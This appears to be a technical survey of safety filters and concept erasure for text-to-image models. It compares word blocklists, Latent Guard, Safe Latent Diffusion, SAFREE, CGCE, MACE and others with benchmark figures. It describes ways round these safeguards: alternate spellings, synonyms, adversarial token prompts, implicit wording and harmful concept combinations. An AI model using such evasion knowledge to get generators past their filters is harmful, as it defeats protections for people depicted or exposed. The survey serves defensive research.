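The simplest check compares the words in a prompt with a list of banned words. In early 2023, Midjourney, a commercial image generator, refused prompts that contained "placenta", "fallopian tubes" or "cervix". This was a temporary measure against shocking and gory images, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023). A reporter for The Intercept found that Midjourney still accepted "liver", "kidney" and "stethoscope" but refused "speculum", a basic gynaecological instrument (*AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion*, 2023).

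Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that blocking prompts produces "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives". For example, Midjourney blocked one user's request for a cheerful picture of a placenta, which she wanted for a friend who studies the organ. It also blocked her prompt "gynecological exam", but when she used the British spelling, "gynaecological", it generated images showing nudity and injuries.

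Microsoft had both problems too. Its Bing Image Creator rejected "Julius Caesar" but accepted "Caesar", according to 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?*. In March 2024, after an employee took concerns about the company's image generator to the US Federal Trade Commission, Microsoft blocked phrases such as "pro choice" and "four twenty". Users could still generate images of violent car crashes, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024).

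Some of these errors depend on how the program matches words. If it looks for a banned string anywhere in the text, a search for "brat" also finds "celebration". This example comes from *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), which concerns the captions of training images. Matching whole words avoids such false matches, but a search for "murder" then misses "murdered".

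More fundamentally, single words are poor evidence of harm. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) lists the most frequent keywords in unsafe prompts, including "clown" for terrifying content, "sword" for weapons and "caricature" for political satire. Blocking these words would also block circus posters and pictures of knights, but leaving them off the list would miss some of the unsafe prompts they came from.

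Midjourney's founder, David Holz, told The Intercept that he was testing a replacement that wouldn't rely on banned words. Researchers have mostly kept using lists but changed what they compare them with.

### Latent Guard

*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) compares meanings instead of spellings. It adds a small trainable network on top of the text encoder, which stays unchanged. Directly comparing the encoder's vectors for a prompt and for "murder" works badly because the other words in the prompt dilute the signal. In the added network's cross-attention layer, the query comes from the listed concept, and the keys and values come from the prompt's tokens. When the program checks "a man gets murdered" against "murder", the last word can therefore count for far more than the other three.

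Training this network required a dataset of harmful prompts, each tied to a concept. None existed, so Liu and colleagues built one called CoPro. They used a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, to generate harmful concepts and ended up with 723. For each concept, the model then generated image captions containing its exact wording, along with a harmless rewrite of every caption. For example, "a man gets murdered" might become "a man gets kissed". They used 578 concepts for training and held out 145 for testing.

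CoPro also contains two disguised versions of each harmful caption. One replaces the concept with a synonym. The other replaces it with 20 tokens that look unrelated to the concept. An optimisation program picks these tokens so that the encoder gives the caption nearly the same vector as the original. CoPro contains 226,104 prompts in total.

During training, the program pulls a concept's vector towards the vector of a harmful caption that contains it. It pushes the concept's vector away from those of the caption's harmless rewrite and the other captions in the batch. Without the harmless rewrites, Latent Guard's score for separating synonym prompts from safe ones dropped from 0.914 to 0.607, where 0.5 is guessing.

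Once trained, the network applies a simple rule. It blocks a prompt $p$ if the prompt comes too close to any concept on the list $\mathcal C$:

$$\min_{c\in\mathcal C}\;D\big(h_c,\,h_{p,c}\big)<\kappa$$

Here $h_c$ is the vector for concept $c$, $h_{p,c}$ is the prompt's vector when the program checks it against $c$, and $D$ is the cosine distance between them. Liu and colleagues tuned the threshold $\kappa$ on separate validation prompts. Checking one prompt against 578 concepts takes about a millisecond.

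The table shows the percentage of prompts that each method classified correctly. Every test contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so guessing would score about 50%.

| | Trained concepts: explicit | Trained: synonym | Trained: adversarial | Held-out concepts: explicit | Held-out: synonym | Held-out: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain word list | 80.5 | 54.9 | 58.7 | 89.5 | 48.2 | 49.4 |
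| Language model, no list | 74.7 | 76.4 | 86.7 | 74.6 | 75.7 | 86.2 |
| Latent Guard | 86.8 | 82.8 | 82.9 | 86.7 | 82.4 | 81.9 |

A plain word list does well when the prompt contains the listed word, and it beats Latent Guard on the held-out concepts. With synonyms, the word list does no better than chance, while Latent Guard loses only about four points. The adversarial scores make sense because the attack chooses tokens that approximate the encoder's vector for the banned concept. Latent Guard uses those same vectors, so a successful attack ends up close to an entry on the list.

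The held-out concepts were new to the network, but Liu and colleagues put all 145 of them on the list that Latent Guard checked. The scores therefore show that an operator can add a concept to the list without retraining the network, which is useful for, say, protecting a newly elected president from fake images. They don't show that Latent Guard can detect harmful concepts that aren't on the list.

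Another of their experiments comes closer to testing that. They removed entries from the list at random and measured accuracy again:

| Share of the list kept | Trained concepts, explicit prompts (%) | Held-out concepts, explicit prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.8 | 86.7 |
| 50% | 86.1 | 80.9 |
| 25% | 84.9 | 74.0 |
| 10% | 81.0 | 62.0 |

Removing a concept from Latent Guard's list makes little difference if the concept appeared in training, but makes performance much worse if it didn't. The training examples seem to act as a second, unwritten list. Part of the gap may come from the size of the shortened lists, since a tenth of the 578 concepts seen in training is about 58 entries, while a tenth of the 145 unseen concepts is only 14 or 15. On Unsafe Diffusion, a separate collection of prompts, cutting the list to a tenth lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 54.8%, even though all of these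 entries had been in the training data.

Liu and colleagues also trained a network without a list, using the same design and the same captions, to answer only "safe" or "unsafe". It scored 73.7% on Unsafe Diffusion, against 79.4% for Latent Guard with its full list, and 65.4% against 70.1% on a mixture of I2P prompts and harmless captions. The method without a list therefore generalised worse in these tests. But both systems had learned from the same 578 concepts, so the comparison tests how to use that knowledge and gives little evidence about harms outside it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the concepts being checked, and they leave it to users to supply suitable ones.

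### Safe Latent Diffusion

Latent Guard can only refuse a prompt. Safe Latent Diffusion, SAFREE and CGCE are steering methods, which alter generation instead of blocking it. All three still need someone to write down what to avoid.

Schramowski and colleagues based Safe Latent Diffusion's twenty terms, which also include "nudity", "drug use" and "weapons", on the content policies of services such as OpenAI's DALL-E. The text encoder processes all twenty together, as a single safety text. At each step, the network then predicts the noise three times: with no prompt, with the user's prompt $c$, and with the safety text $c_S$. The guidance formula gains one term, $\gamma_t$:

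$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)-\gamma_t\big]$$

$$\gamma_t=\mu\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

Without $\mu$, this would push every number in the latent away from the safety text, whatever the user had asked for. The factor $\mu$ restricts the push to places where the prompt appears to be heading towards harm. For each number in the latent, let $d$ be the prediction for the prompt minus the prediction for the safety text. Then

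$$\mu=\begin{cases}\min\big(1,\;s_S\,|d|\big)&\text{if } d<\lambda\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is a threshold and $s_S$ sets the strength. (The published formula has a maximum in place of the minimum, but Schramowski and colleagues describe a factor that can't exceed 1.)

In the earlier example, the prediction is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, so ordinary guidance at $s=7.5$ gives 0.95. If the safety text gives 0.35 at the medium setting ($\lambda=0.01$, $s_S=1000$), then $d=-0.05$, which is below the threshold, so $\mu=1$ and $\gamma_t=0.15$. The result is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.15) = −0.175, and this part of the image moves away from the listed content. If the safety text had given 0.22, $d$ would be 0.08, $\mu$ would be 0, and the result would stay at 0.95.

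Two further adjustments control how much of the picture changes. A warm-up period delays the correction, and a momentum term strengthens it where its direction stays the same from step to step. Schramowski and colleagues offer four settings. The weak setting waits 15 steps and removes superficial blood splatters, but it may leave nudity in an oil painting. The medium setting tends to put a nude figure in a bikini, and the two strongest produce something more like a dress. The maximum setting starts at once, with $\lambda=1$, so the correction applies to almost the whole image.

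On I2P, the detectors flagged 39% of images without the method, and 29%, 19%, 13% and 9% at its four settings, from weakest to strongest. A much simpler method, which uses the safety text as a *negative prompt* by putting it in place of the empty prompt in ordinary classifier-free guidance, lowered the figure to 18%, about the same as the medium setting. At that strength, the main benefit of the more complex method is that the image stays closer to what the user would have got with no safety measure. Only the two strongest settings clearly remove more harmful content than the negative prompt does.

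I2P also favors this list, because fourteen of the list's twenty terms, including "humiliation", "theft" and "obscene gestures", match word for word the keywords that Schramowski and colleagues used to collect the I2P prompts. The prompts seldom contain these words, so the results show that the method works beyond the listed wording. But they can't show how well it works on harms outside the list, since the benchmark and the list cover nearly the same harms.

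Adding terms only requires editing a sentence. But Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Collides* that terms from different categories can weaken one another when a single text combines them.

### SAFREE

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, intervene earlier, on the encoded prompt. The user lists some phrases for each unwanted concept, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" for nudity. The vectors for these phrases become the columns of a matrix $C$, and all the mixtures of the columns form a subspace, which here stands for the concept. Any vector splits into a part inside the subspace and a part at right angles to it. The matrix

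$$P_C=C\,(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}$$

gives the first part, and $I-P_C$ gives the second.

SAFREE first works out which tokens connect the prompt to the concept. It leaves out one token at a time, averages the vectors of the others to get $\bar p_{\setminus i}$, and measures how far this average lies from the subspace:

$$d_i=\big\lVert(I-P_C)\,\bar p_{\setminus i}\big\rVert$$

If the distance grows when token $i$ is missing, that token was pulling the prompt towards the concept. SAFREE flags the token if $d_i$ is more than 1% above the average for the other tokens, and replaces its vector $p_i$ with

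$$p_i'=P_{\mathcal I}\,(I-P_C)\,p_i$$

The second projection, $P_{\mathcal I}$, maps the result back into the space spanned by the prompt's averages $\bar p_{\setminus i}$, so the new vector still fits the rest of the prompt.

The two-dimensional example from the discussion of UCE also applies to SAFREE. Suppose the concept lies along $(1,0)$ and the prompt has three tokens, $(0.8,0.6)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,1)$. Leaving out the first token gives an average of $(0,1)$, which is at distance 1 from the concept's line. Leaving out either of the other tokens gives $(0.4,0.8)$, at distance 0.8. SAFREE flags the first token because 1 is 25% more than 0.8, and changes it to $(0,0.6)$.

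UCE's edited matrix changed this vector in exactly the same way and left the same amount of it in place. But UCE changes the vector in every later prompt, while SAFREE changes it only when the rest of the sentence makes the token stand out.

SAFREE uses the filtered prompt for only some of the denoising steps, about five if filtering hardly changes the prompt and more if the change is large. It also weakens some of the broad, low-frequency features in the latent where the filtered prompt makes them stronger than the original prompt does.

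Yoon and colleagues tested how well SAFREE prevents nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. On I2P prompts, they report a harmful rate of 3.4% with SAFREE, compared with 17.8% for the unprotected model, 11.5% for Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting and 10.3% for UCE. On four sets of adversarial prompts, the unprotected model's rates ranged from 69.7% to 98.7%, and SAFREE's from 11.4% to 58.5%. MACE, the erasure method for long lists, had lower harmful rates than SAFREE on all five sets, but its images matched ordinary prompts less well, with a CLIP score of 29.4 against SAFREE's 31.1.

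Finding the right tokens seems to matter more than the projection. When Yoon and colleagues blanked out the flagged tokens instead, the rate of harmful images on one adversarial set was 43.0%, against 41.7% with the projection alone. On another set, blanking did better, with a rate of 51.2% against the projection's 59.7%. The projection gave slightly better image quality.

SAFREE relies on tokens that stand out, so a prompt that spreads its meaning over many harmless words is hard for it to detect. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that much more implicit prompts, which lead up to the harmful content step by step, can still get past it.

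### CGCE

*CGCE* (Nguyen and Patel, 2025) replaces the subspace with a classifier that checks the whole prompt, partly because SAFREE has little effect on newer models such as FLUX.1, whose text encoder mixes the meaning of each word into its neighbours.

CGCE needs both a name and examples for each concept. The name is a short text. For nudity, it is "sexual, nudity, sex, porn, naked". The examples are 1,000 contrastive pairs written by language models, such as "A woman cooking in the kitchen" and the same sentence with "nude" added. The classifier takes the encoded prompt and the encoded name and estimates the probability that the prompt contains the concept.

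Like Latent Guard, CGCE uses cross-attention to compare the prompt with the banned concept's name, but it reverses their roles. The prompt's tokens supply the queries, and the words of the name supply the keys and values, so each token gets a score for how closely it matches one of those words. These scores determine which parts of the prompt CGCE changes.

If the probability is 0.5 or less, the prompt goes to the image model untouched. Otherwise CGCE changes the encoded prompt, $e$, in the direction that lowers the probability, $f$:

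$$g=w\odot\nabla_e f(e,e_c),\qquad e\;\leftarrow\;e-\eta\,\frac{\lVert e\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}\,g$$

Here $e_c$ is the encoded name, $w$ holds the token scores, $\odot$ multiplies each token's gradient by its score, and $\eta$ is the step size. This is the same gradient descent that normally trains a network, but it adjusts the prompt instead of the network's weights. One or two steps are usually enough.

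Those steps can be large, because the fraction in the formula makes each one $\eta$ times as long as the encoded prompt, and $\eta$ is 1 for nudity. The classifier's false alarm rate therefore matters. It flagged 7.2% of 30,000 ordinary captions with the CLIP encoder and 11.3% with the T5 encoder that newer models use.

Images for the captions wrongly flagged using CLIP still came out fairly well, with a CLIP score of 30.7 instead of 31.8. Nguyen and Patel attribute this to the small gradients that harmless words produce. But the formula divides by the gradient's length, so the gradient's overall size can't limit the change. A likelier reason is that the scores $w$ concentrate the change on a few tokens.

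Nguyen and Patel compared the three steering methods on nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first four columns give harmful rates in per cent, and the three sets after I2P contain adversarial prompts.

| Method | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk | CLIP score on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 97.2 | 63.6 | 97.2 | 31.3 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (maximum) | 15.7 | 64.2 | 35.6 | 21.8 | 29.2 |
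| SAFREE | 12.4 | 74.7 | 44.7 | 81.0 | 30.7 |
| CGCE | 4.6 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 27.5 | 31.0 |

CGCE is clearly ahead here, except on UnlearnDiffAtk, where Safe Latent Diffusion does better but produces images that match their prompts considerably less well. The figures for SAFREE are hard to reconcile with those in its own paper. Yoon and colleagues measured 11.4% on Ring-A-Bell, while Nguyen and Patel measured 74.7%. The unprotected model also scored higher in the later test, so its prompts or detector settings were probably harsher. But the ranking changed too, with SAFREE easily beating Safe Latent Diffusion on Ring-A-Bell in the first paper and losing to it in the second. Researchers who test rival methods against their own seldom get the best out of the rivals. Until someone neutral repeats these tests, the existence of a large gap between CGCE and SAFREE is more certain than its exact size.

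CGCE also works on prompts that avoid the listed words. Nguyen and Patel had a language model write 100 stories of about 60 words each that suggest nudity without explicit vocabulary, for example by describing the philosopher Diogenes, who has given up even his clothes. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity for 31% of them. SAFREE reduced this to 10%, and CGCE reduced it to zero.

These stories are a hard test of unlisted wording, but the harm in them is still nudity, which was named in advance and covered by 1,000 of the classifier's training examples. The other concepts Nguyen and Patel tested were Van Gogh's style and churches. To block gore as well, an operator would have to name it, generate another set of pairs, train another classifier and find a suitable step size, and repeat this for every further harm.

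## What does a list of banned concepts miss, and does a longer list help?

A harmful request can succeed even when its concept is on the list of banned concepts, because the method may not connect the request's wording with that concept or may not suppress every visual form of it. A request can also belong to a category that nobody listed, or combine things that are harmless separately. Harmful combinations are often unlisted too, and a longer list helps with missing categories and combinations only if somebody thinks of them.

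### Other wordings of a listed concept

Erasing a concept by name misses other ways of describing it. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, call this problem the "word concept abyss". For example, a model with "nudity" erased can still generate nude images when the prompt names a pornographic actor. Thesauruses don't list such names as synonyms for nudity, and new names keep appearing. Zhu and colleagues conclude that nobody can list all the descriptions related to a concept.

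Their method, SAGE, replaces the fixed word with a vector that keeps changing during training. SAGE compares the model it is editing with the original and looks for a vector near the edge of the concept that still brings the concept back. It erases that vector with the same negative guidance as ESD, then searches again. Only the text encoder changes, so other models that share the encoder can use the result without retraining. This extends an entry well beyond its literal wording, but the search still starts from a word that somebody chose, and nothing in the method extends it from nudity to gore.

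### Broad concepts with many visual forms

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that methods that work on characters and celebrities do worse on harms because a harm such as violence has no single look, unlike Pikachu or Elon Musk. In their examples, SAFREE and an erasure method called TRCE suppress bloodshed but leave gunfights and riots, which are also violence.

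Their remedy automatically splits a broad concept into its typical forms. For each harm, they write 400 prompts and a near-identical harmless version of each, then generate four images from every prompt. CLIP turns the images into vectors, and the program subtracts the vectors of the harmless images from those of the harmful ones. It then sorts the differences into 16 clusters. The centre of each cluster is a *prototype*, which might correspond to gunfights, for example. Because the image model takes text vectors as input, a further optimisation finds a prompt vector $p_k$ that matches each prototype.

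When a user's prompt arrives, the program picks the closest prototype, $p_{k^*}$, and subtracts its effect from ordinary guidance:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big]-\beta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p_{k^*})-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength. If no prototype is close enough to the prompt, the last term drops out and the model generates the image as usual.

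On I2P, the Q16 detector flagged 35.6% of images from unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4, 8.8% with SAFREE, 5.7% with TRCE and 5.2% with prototypes. The half-point lead over TRCE is too small to prove much, and TRCE did better on shocking images and illegal activity. More direct support for the idea comes from a separate experiment in which Cai and colleagues varied the number of prototypes from 1 to 128 for sexual content and for shocking images. Detections fell as the number rose to 16, then fell little further.

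They settled on 16 prototypes for each harm, two for a cartoon character and one for a painter's style. These numbers show roughly how much more a word like "violence" covers than a name like "Van Gogh". The prototypes can only represent what the 400 prompts describe, so if no prompt mentions a riot, no cluster will form around riots.

### Harmless concepts that are harmful together

A list of single banned concepts misses images that are unsafe only because they combine acceptable concepts. *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a child drinking wine. Banning "child" or "wine" would be absurd, and there is no established list of risky combinations to work from.

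Writing such a list would take a long time. Suppose a model may draw 100 everyday things. They form

$$\frac{100\times 99}{2}=4{,}950\ \text{pairs}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{100\times 99\times 98}{6}=161{,}700\ \text{triples}$$

A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need two weeks of full-time work for the pairs and well over a year for the triples. A vocabulary of 100 things is also tiny, and one of 1,000 would have 499,500 pairs. Most of these combinations are harmless, so the finished list would be far shorter, but someone would still have to check every combination to write it.

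Nie and colleagues shorten the search by starting from a theme. Their method, COGFD, takes one combination, such as "kids drink wine", and has GPT-4 write others with the same meaning. A second GPT-4 agent checks the results, and in one case it changed "youth drinks beverage" to "youth drinks alcoholic beverages". Training then pushes the model's predictions for these combinations away from the original predictions, while keeping those for "kid" and "wine" the same. This is done only for the early denoising steps, which determine what appears together in the picture.

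To test COGFD, the researchers collected ten themes with 100 concept combinations each. They gave the method one combination from each theme and tested it on the other 99, with people judging the images. COGFD reduced harmful images more than the five rival erasure methods in every theme. So one entry can cover many paraphrases, provided somebody has picked the theme. That choice is contestable. The themes include underage drinking and guns in schools, but also Muslims with pork and Muslims with alcohol, and plenty of people would see nothing unsafe in a picture of an adult with a glass of wine.

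A later and larger test is less encouraging. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, had a language model propose risky pairs while playing people of different ages, faiths and occupations, and experts narrowed the proposals down to 51. A syringe with white powder suggests drug use, and a banana with milk can be a sexual innuendo. The resulting benchmark, TwoHamsters, contains 5,851 prompts that combine such pairs. (Hamsters are solitary animals, and two in one cage may kill each other.)

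Newer models look worse on this test, largely because they follow instructions better:

| Model | Images that show both things (%) | Harm avoided, all prompts (%) | Harm avoided when both things appear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.6 | 58.5 | 14.7 |
| SDXL | 76.8 | 28.5 | 6.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.4 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| FLUX.1 | 99.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 seems fairly safe in the third column, but mostly because it often fails to draw both things. The last column corrects for this, and no model does well there.

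Zhang and colleagues also applied nine defences to SDXL, using the ten pairs with the most prompts. The most effective defence raised the rate of avoided harm from 22.8% to 44.6%, and COGFD raised it to 37.6%. When both things in a pair appeared in the picture, no defence avoided harm more than 15% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from leaving one of them out.

These figures rely on a classifier that the researchers built for the purpose, and some of the pairs are doubtful. One is a child and an arcade, which is supposed to suggest underage gambling. Most pictures of a child in an arcade are innocent, and a rule against the pair would block them too.

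Filters also miss many of the harmful combinations. Stable Diffusion's own safety filter caught none of them, and LlavaGuard caught 47%. NSFW-T, which reads the prompt, caught 83%, but its published accuracy and precision imply that it also flagged about 35% of the safe examples.

Training a detector on listed pairs helps substantially, but less with pairs it hasn't seen. Before such training, an image detector called MultiHeaded caught 21.5% of the harmful images. After training on half of the TwoHamsters samples, it caught 90.6% of the rest, which were new images of the same pairs. When Zhang and colleagues instead kept half of the pairs out of training, it caught 68.3% of the images showing those pairs, and about half of its alarms were false. A second detector improved from 24.7% to 84.9% for familiar pairs and 69.9% for new ones. The detectors seem to learn something about harmful combinations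 in general, but which pairs are on the list still matters.

Hateful stereotypes are easier to handle, because researchers have documented many of them. Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues (2026) store them in *TIDIER* as patterns with a subject, a relation and an object, such as Muslims with weapons. They wrote seven patterns by hand from the research literature and extracted 24 more from collections of hate speech. When a prompt matches a pattern, the program rewrites the whole phrase but keeps the identity. "A Muslim architect" matches no pattern, so it passes unchanged.

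They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 at best. For prompts that imply hatred without using a slur, matching listed words scored 0.41. Adding the patterns raised this to 0.79, and a further check for similar meanings raised it to 0.81. Listing combinations clearly works for stereotypes that are on the list. When Kaippilly Mana and colleagues removed entries, the scores fell:

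| Share of entries kept | F1, explicit hatred | F1, implied hatred |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 75% | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.58 |

Half the list works nearly as well as the full list against explicit hatred, presumably because hateful prompts tend to contain several revealing words. An implied stereotype may match only one pattern, and if the list lacks that pattern, little else in the prompt reveals the stereotype.

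### Categories that nobody listed

A list of banned concepts can miss a whole category of harm. Zhang and colleagues combined the content policies of OpenAI, Midjourney, Google and Meta with three research benchmarks into ten categories of harm. Two of them, political content and harm to public health, have no obvious counterpart among the twenty terms of Safe Latent Diffusion. I2P, the field's most common benchmark, has no category for them either, so a method can score perfectly on it even if no one has tested the method on fake election photographs.

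Reading a list doesn't reveal how much is missing from it, but a log of past requests can provide an estimate. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. It relies on the kinds of thing that have turned up exactly once. If $N_1$ kinds appear once among $N$ observations, then

$$P(\text{the next observation is of a new kind})\approx\frac{N_1}{N}$$

In a hypothetical example, a company logs 1,000 harmful requests and sorts them by kind. Nudity turns up hundreds of times, while 60 kinds turn up exactly once. Dividing 60 by 1,000 gives the Good-Turing estimate that about 6% of the next harmful requests will be of a kind that isn't in the log.

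This is because 60 of the 1,000 requests in the log are the only ones of their kind. If we picked a request at random, there would be a 6% chance that its kind was new to someone who had seen only the other 999. The next request to arrive is in much the same position, so the chance that its kind is new is also about 6%.

Even if the company's list includes every kind of request in the log, about 6% of harmful requests, or one in 17, will still be of a new kind. Collecting more requests helps, but slowly. If the log grew to 10,000 requests and 200 kinds had appeared only once, the estimate would be 2%.

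Real services would probably do worse than the estimate. It assumes that future requests resemble past ones, but people who want to get around a list will look for whatever it lacks. The log contains only requests that somebody recognised as harmful. The estimate also depends on how finely the company sorts them. If it files gunfights and riots together under "violence", fewer kinds of request will appear only once and the estimate will fall, even though a method that suppresses bloodshed may still miss both.

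### One hundred celebrities in five seconds

Before 2024, erasure methods usually handled fewer than five concepts at a time. Erasing concepts one after another tends to undo earlier edits during later training, and erasing them together makes the edits interfere with each other. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) raised the number to 100 by erasing each concept separately and then merging the results.

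The text encoder mixes the words of a prompt, so the words around the target carry traces of it. When Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with the one that marks the end of the text, the model still generated a puppy. MACE therefore begins by editing $W_K$ and $W_V$ with a least-squares formula much like UCE's, but applies it to the neighbouring words. In a prompt about an airplane, this edit gives the other words the outputs they would have had if the prompt had said "sky" instead.

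Next, it trains a small correction for each concept, called a LoRA. This matrix, $\Delta W_i$, is the product of two thin matrices, so there are few numbers to learn. The original model draws eight pictures of the concept, a segmentation program marks where the concept appears, and training weakens the attention between those areas and the concept's name. Training concentrates on the later part of generation, when a vague face has turned into a particular person, so erasing the actor Paul Walker has little effect on Paul Wesley.

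Simply averaging 100 of these corrections would weaken them all. MACE instead looks for one matrix that treats each concept as that concept's own correction would. With one vector $e_i$ per concept, it solves

$$\min_{W}\;\sum_{i=1}^{100}\big\lVert We_i-(W'+\Delta W_i)\,e_i\big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j\lVert Wp_j-W_0p_j\rVert^2$$

where $W'$ is the matrix after the first edit, $W_0$ is the original, the $p_j$ are vectors to preserve and $\lambda$ sets their importance. As with UCE, the answer comes from a formula and needs no training.

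*SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does without the separate corrections. Like Double Projections, it allows only changes that have no effect on the vectors to preserve, so it also has fewer directions left for edits as the preservation list grows. Each vector in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, so a long and varied list leaves almost no room for erasing anything. SPEED shortens the list by dropping the concepts that an unrestricted edit would disturb less than average. It also adds slight variations of the remaining concepts, and it keeps the empty prompt and the token that starts every prompt fixed.

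The standard test erases celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checks whether a face-recognition program still recognises them and 100 other celebrities. The figures are percentages of images recognised.

| Method | 10 erased: erased people | 10 erased: others | 100 erased: erased people | 100 erased: others | Time for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 89.7 | 90.2 | 89.7 | – |
| Concept Ablation | 60.8 | 77.9 | 42.9 | 58.8 | 2.5 hours |
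| UCE | 0.2 | 71.2 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 2.1 seconds |
| MACE | 1.6 | 87.7 | 4.8 | 80.2 | 29 minutes |
| SPEED | 1.8 | 89.1 | 5.9 | 85.5 | 5.0 seconds |

UCE removes all 100 people on the list but also ruins images of most other people. MACE and SPEED work almost as well with 100 names as with 10, so the length of a list is no longer much of an obstacle in itself.

These lists mostly contain concepts that aren't harms. SPEED's main tests cover celebrities, cartoon characters and painters' styles. Three of MACE's four tasks are objects, celebrities and styles, and only the fourth, explicit content, is a harm. A celebrity has a name that most prompts use and a face that a program can recognise. The celebrity test also relies on five prompt templates per person, so it gives little evidence of what happens when a prompt describes the person without naming them. On the harmful pairs in TwoHamsters, SPEED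 and COGFD both avoided 37.6% of harm. No comparable experiment has erased 100 different harms, and it isn't obvious which 100 harms such a list would include.

### When the entries interfere with one another

*When Safety Collides* (Xiang et al.) tested the assumption that a list with more categories of harm gives more protection, and found that it can be badly wrong for Safe Latent Diffusion. Companies that list harms usually put all the categories together because they make this assumption.

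They ran 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts from T2VSafetyBench, a collection made for testing video generators, through Stable Diffusion 1.5. They varied only the categories on the safety list. They used NudeNet to check the images from the sexual prompts and Q16 to check those from the violent ones. The table gives the harmful rates as percentages.

| Categories on the list | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
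|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 |
| All seven | 48.8 | 13.6 |

A list of only the sexual terms leaves almost no nudity. Adding the other six categories for extra safety makes nudity about fifteen times as common, and nearly half of the images are then harmful.

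The table also shows that a list sometimes helps even when it omits the prompt's category. Terms for illegal activity make almost no difference on sexual prompts, but every list helps on violent prompts, where even the sexual terms cut the rate in half. Some harms may overlap. But Q16 flags inappropriate content of any kind, so part of the drop could come from images that became less sexual without becoming less violent.

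The hate list appears to make nudity more common than no protection at all. That result is weaker than it looks, because a difference of five points on 500 prompts could be partly chance. To see how general the pattern was, Xiang and colleagues repeated the test with a shorter list and a longer one, with SAFREE, and on Stable Diffusion 3. These are the rates for sexual prompts:

| Set-up | No safety method | Sexual terms only | Hate terms only | All categories |
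|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, 7 terms | 67.2 | 12.2 | 72.7 | 42.9 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, 20 terms | 67.2 | 3.2 | 72.4 | 48.8 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, 42 terms | 67.2 | 2.8 | 67.4 | 25.8 |
| SAFREE | 67.2 | 32.6 | 72.6 | 63.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 51.0 | 7.8 | 50.2 | 18.2 |

The increase from the hate terms disappears with the longest list and on Stable Diffusion 3. In every case, though, the hate terms give no real protection against nudity, and the full list works much worse than the sexual terms alone. This gap is smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a diffusion transformer.

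The full list of 42 terms did better than the full list of 20. But when the researchers combined only the hate and sexual terms, those from the longer list let through 28.2%, compared with 5.8% for those from the shorter list. The result depends on which terms are combined and how they are worded, so it is hard to find a simple rule about length.

### Misaligned and cancelling directions

Xiang and colleagues explain the failures with the geometry of guidance. Each category $h_i$ has its own direction, which is the difference it makes to the predicted noise:

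$$g_i=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,h_i)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)$$

Safe Latent Diffusion pushes the image away from banned concepts. When the researchers plotted the directions for different categories, some partly overlapped, others pointed in opposite directions, and their arrangement changed from one denoising step to the next.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the consequences. Let the direction for sexual content be $(1,0)$ and the direction for hate be $(-0.6,0.8)$. A method that uses only the hate direction pushes the image along $(0.6,-0.8)$, which is a misaligned direction because the 0.6 moves the image towards sexual content. If the method averages the two directions, it gets $(0.2,0.4)$. It then pushes away from sexual content with a strength of only 0.2, compared with 1 for the sexual list alone, because the two directions partly cancel.

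The researchers measured the cancelling by comparing each category's direction with the combined one:

$$\frac{g_{\text{all}}\cdot g_i}{\lVert g_{\text{all}}\rVert\,\lVert g_i\rVert}$$

This value is 1 if the combined direction matches the category's own and negative if it points the other way. In the illustration, it is 0.45 for sexual content. In the real model, the value for sexual content was notably low on sexual prompts, where a high value matters most.

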